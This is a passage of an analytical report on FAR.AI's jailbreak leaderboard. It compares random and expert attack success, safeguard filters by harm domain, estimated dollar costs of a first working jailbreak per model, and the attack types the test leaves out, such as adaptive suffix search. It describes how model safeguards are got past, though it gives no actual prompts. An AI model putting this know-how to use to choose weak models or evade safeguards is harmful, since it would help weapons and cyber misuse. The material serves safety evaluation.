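The expert's attacks tended to work best where the random ones did. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new kinds.

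The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol did not come from an easier test. In the first round, FAR.AI ran both at a medium reasoning setting and ran Gemini and Grok at their highest, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The previous models from the same two companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

But zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, some 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work. The test shows that random search rarely, if ever, finds a domain-wide jailbreak on these two models.

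### Biology and the other domains

Random search mostly found jailbreaks that worked in a single domain, while the expert's set contained many more that worked in at least three. Mixing effective techniques therefore made attacks work across more domains, as well as making them stronger.

Biology was the exception on both of the weaker models. Random search found no domain-wide biology jailbreak on either, and the expert's attacks, which had found ten on Grok 4.3, found none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable to these attacks as Grok 4.3, or more so. Evidently, a company can fix one domain without fixing the others.

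One likely reason is that companies block biology requests before the model answers. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests without a jailbreak that each company's system blocked this way, averaged over the two types of request.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
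| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 90 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini's system blocked nearly every biology request and almost nothing else, and random search found domain-wide jailbreaks in each of the other four domains. This pattern would be expected if the filter also catches disguised biology requests. Other protections can work too. GPT-5.6 Sol's system let through almost all the chemical and explosives requests, yet no attack passed in those domains. Grok's system blocked some chemical requests, but this did not prevent domain-wide jailbreaks.

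According to the full results, an attack on Grok 4.5 that passes in at least one domain costs 58 dollars on average, and no attack passed in biology. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead describes 58 dollars as enough to develop an attack on Grok that works in every domain tested.

### What one jailbreak costs

An attacker needs one working jailbreak, not 63, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on 103 in total, and stops at the first success. In slightly simplified form, the expected cost is

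$$\bar{c}\,\big[8+\bar{s}\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{W}\cdot R .$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the price of one attempt and $\bar{s}$ is the share of candidates that pass the screen. $|V|$ is the number of candidates, $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps, and $R$ is a correction for attacks that resemble one another. The results, in dollars, are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
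|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |

The correction $R$ can be large. Suppose ten attacks work equally well, and any two share half of their combined techniques. The method counts these as 1.8 distinct attacks and multiplies the cost by 5.5. This increase is hard to justify for an attacker who picks candidates at random, because similarity among the working attacks doesn't change how soon the attacker finds the first one. The estimates for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too high.

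The two ways of counting also give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with an average jailbreak cost of $24. In the table above, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

The ranking of the models is more reliable, because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the threshold, the size of the screen and the other settings. However, $14,200 is a lower bound that appears wherever the test found nothing, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

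The low prices matter even to the companies whose models held up. Zou and colleagues' attackers needed their attack to transfer from an open model to a closed one, but an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public only to the extent that less protected models can't give the same help.

### The Minimal Standard and the attacks it leaves out

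FAR.AI used the same techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get practical help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer could meet it with publicly described defences, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A model that fails lacks protections that competitors already use, but one that passes may still be insecure.

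The main reason is that FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to its target. It excluded GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking because both search repeatedly against the target, which was impractical for so many attacks and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the robustness of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the other two models.

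Cost is a weaker reason for leaving out existing suffixes. A suffix found on an open model can be pasted into a request to Grok without being adapted to Grok. FAR.AI could have tested a set of these suffixes as fixed attacks, but the types of technique it lists do not include them. The leaderboard therefore contains no direct evidence about whether optimised suffixes work on the models it ranks.

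### Old prompts and old methods

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published techniques, expecting exact copies to work less well because companies patch their systems against widely circulated prompts. They argue that the idea behind a prompt still works in a new form.

They did not test copies against rewritten versions, so the first half of this remains an assumption. The second half has some support in their data. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini and in all the domains, though others helped on only one model or in only one domain.

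Companies do not always patch known jailbreaks. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attacks that required little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested.

If a patch blocks a role-play script, a person can reword it in minutes and keep the idea. Nobody can paraphrase a gibberish suffix, so the attacker has to run the search again.

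### Other tests of the same models

Other testers found jailbreaks on the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses in the days between publishing the card and FAR.AI's test. More likely, the results differ because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks but FAR.AI's program could not.

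0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines, we already had 11* (2026) counts 11 working jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access in June, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. FAR.AI found no domain-wide jailbreak on Opus 4.8 either. The two results are compatible because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working on 75 percent of the requests in any domain. Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 between 0DIN's test and FAR.AI's.

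All four models FAR.AI tested now have newer rivals or successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon provided help in 5.7 percent of chemical attempts and 6.2 percent of biological ones, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 1.4 percent of chemical attempts. These averages can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because a rate of 6 percent could mean either that one attack in 16 works on every request, which would be a domain-wide jailbreak, or that every attack works occasionally.

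### Pliny the Liberator's claim

In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that works on all leading models. Pliny's record makes some version of this plausible. According to 0DIN, a Pliny jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 spread widely in June. But none of the tests described above confirms the July claim, which rests on Pliny's word.

FAR.AI's results do not refute it either. A technique could draw one forbidden answer from every leading model and still fall far short of 75 percent in every domain. It could also depend on a person adjusting the wording after each refusal, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not do. To confirm the claim in the sense that matters for weapons, independent testers would have to apply the same technique to each model on a full set of new requests from each domain.
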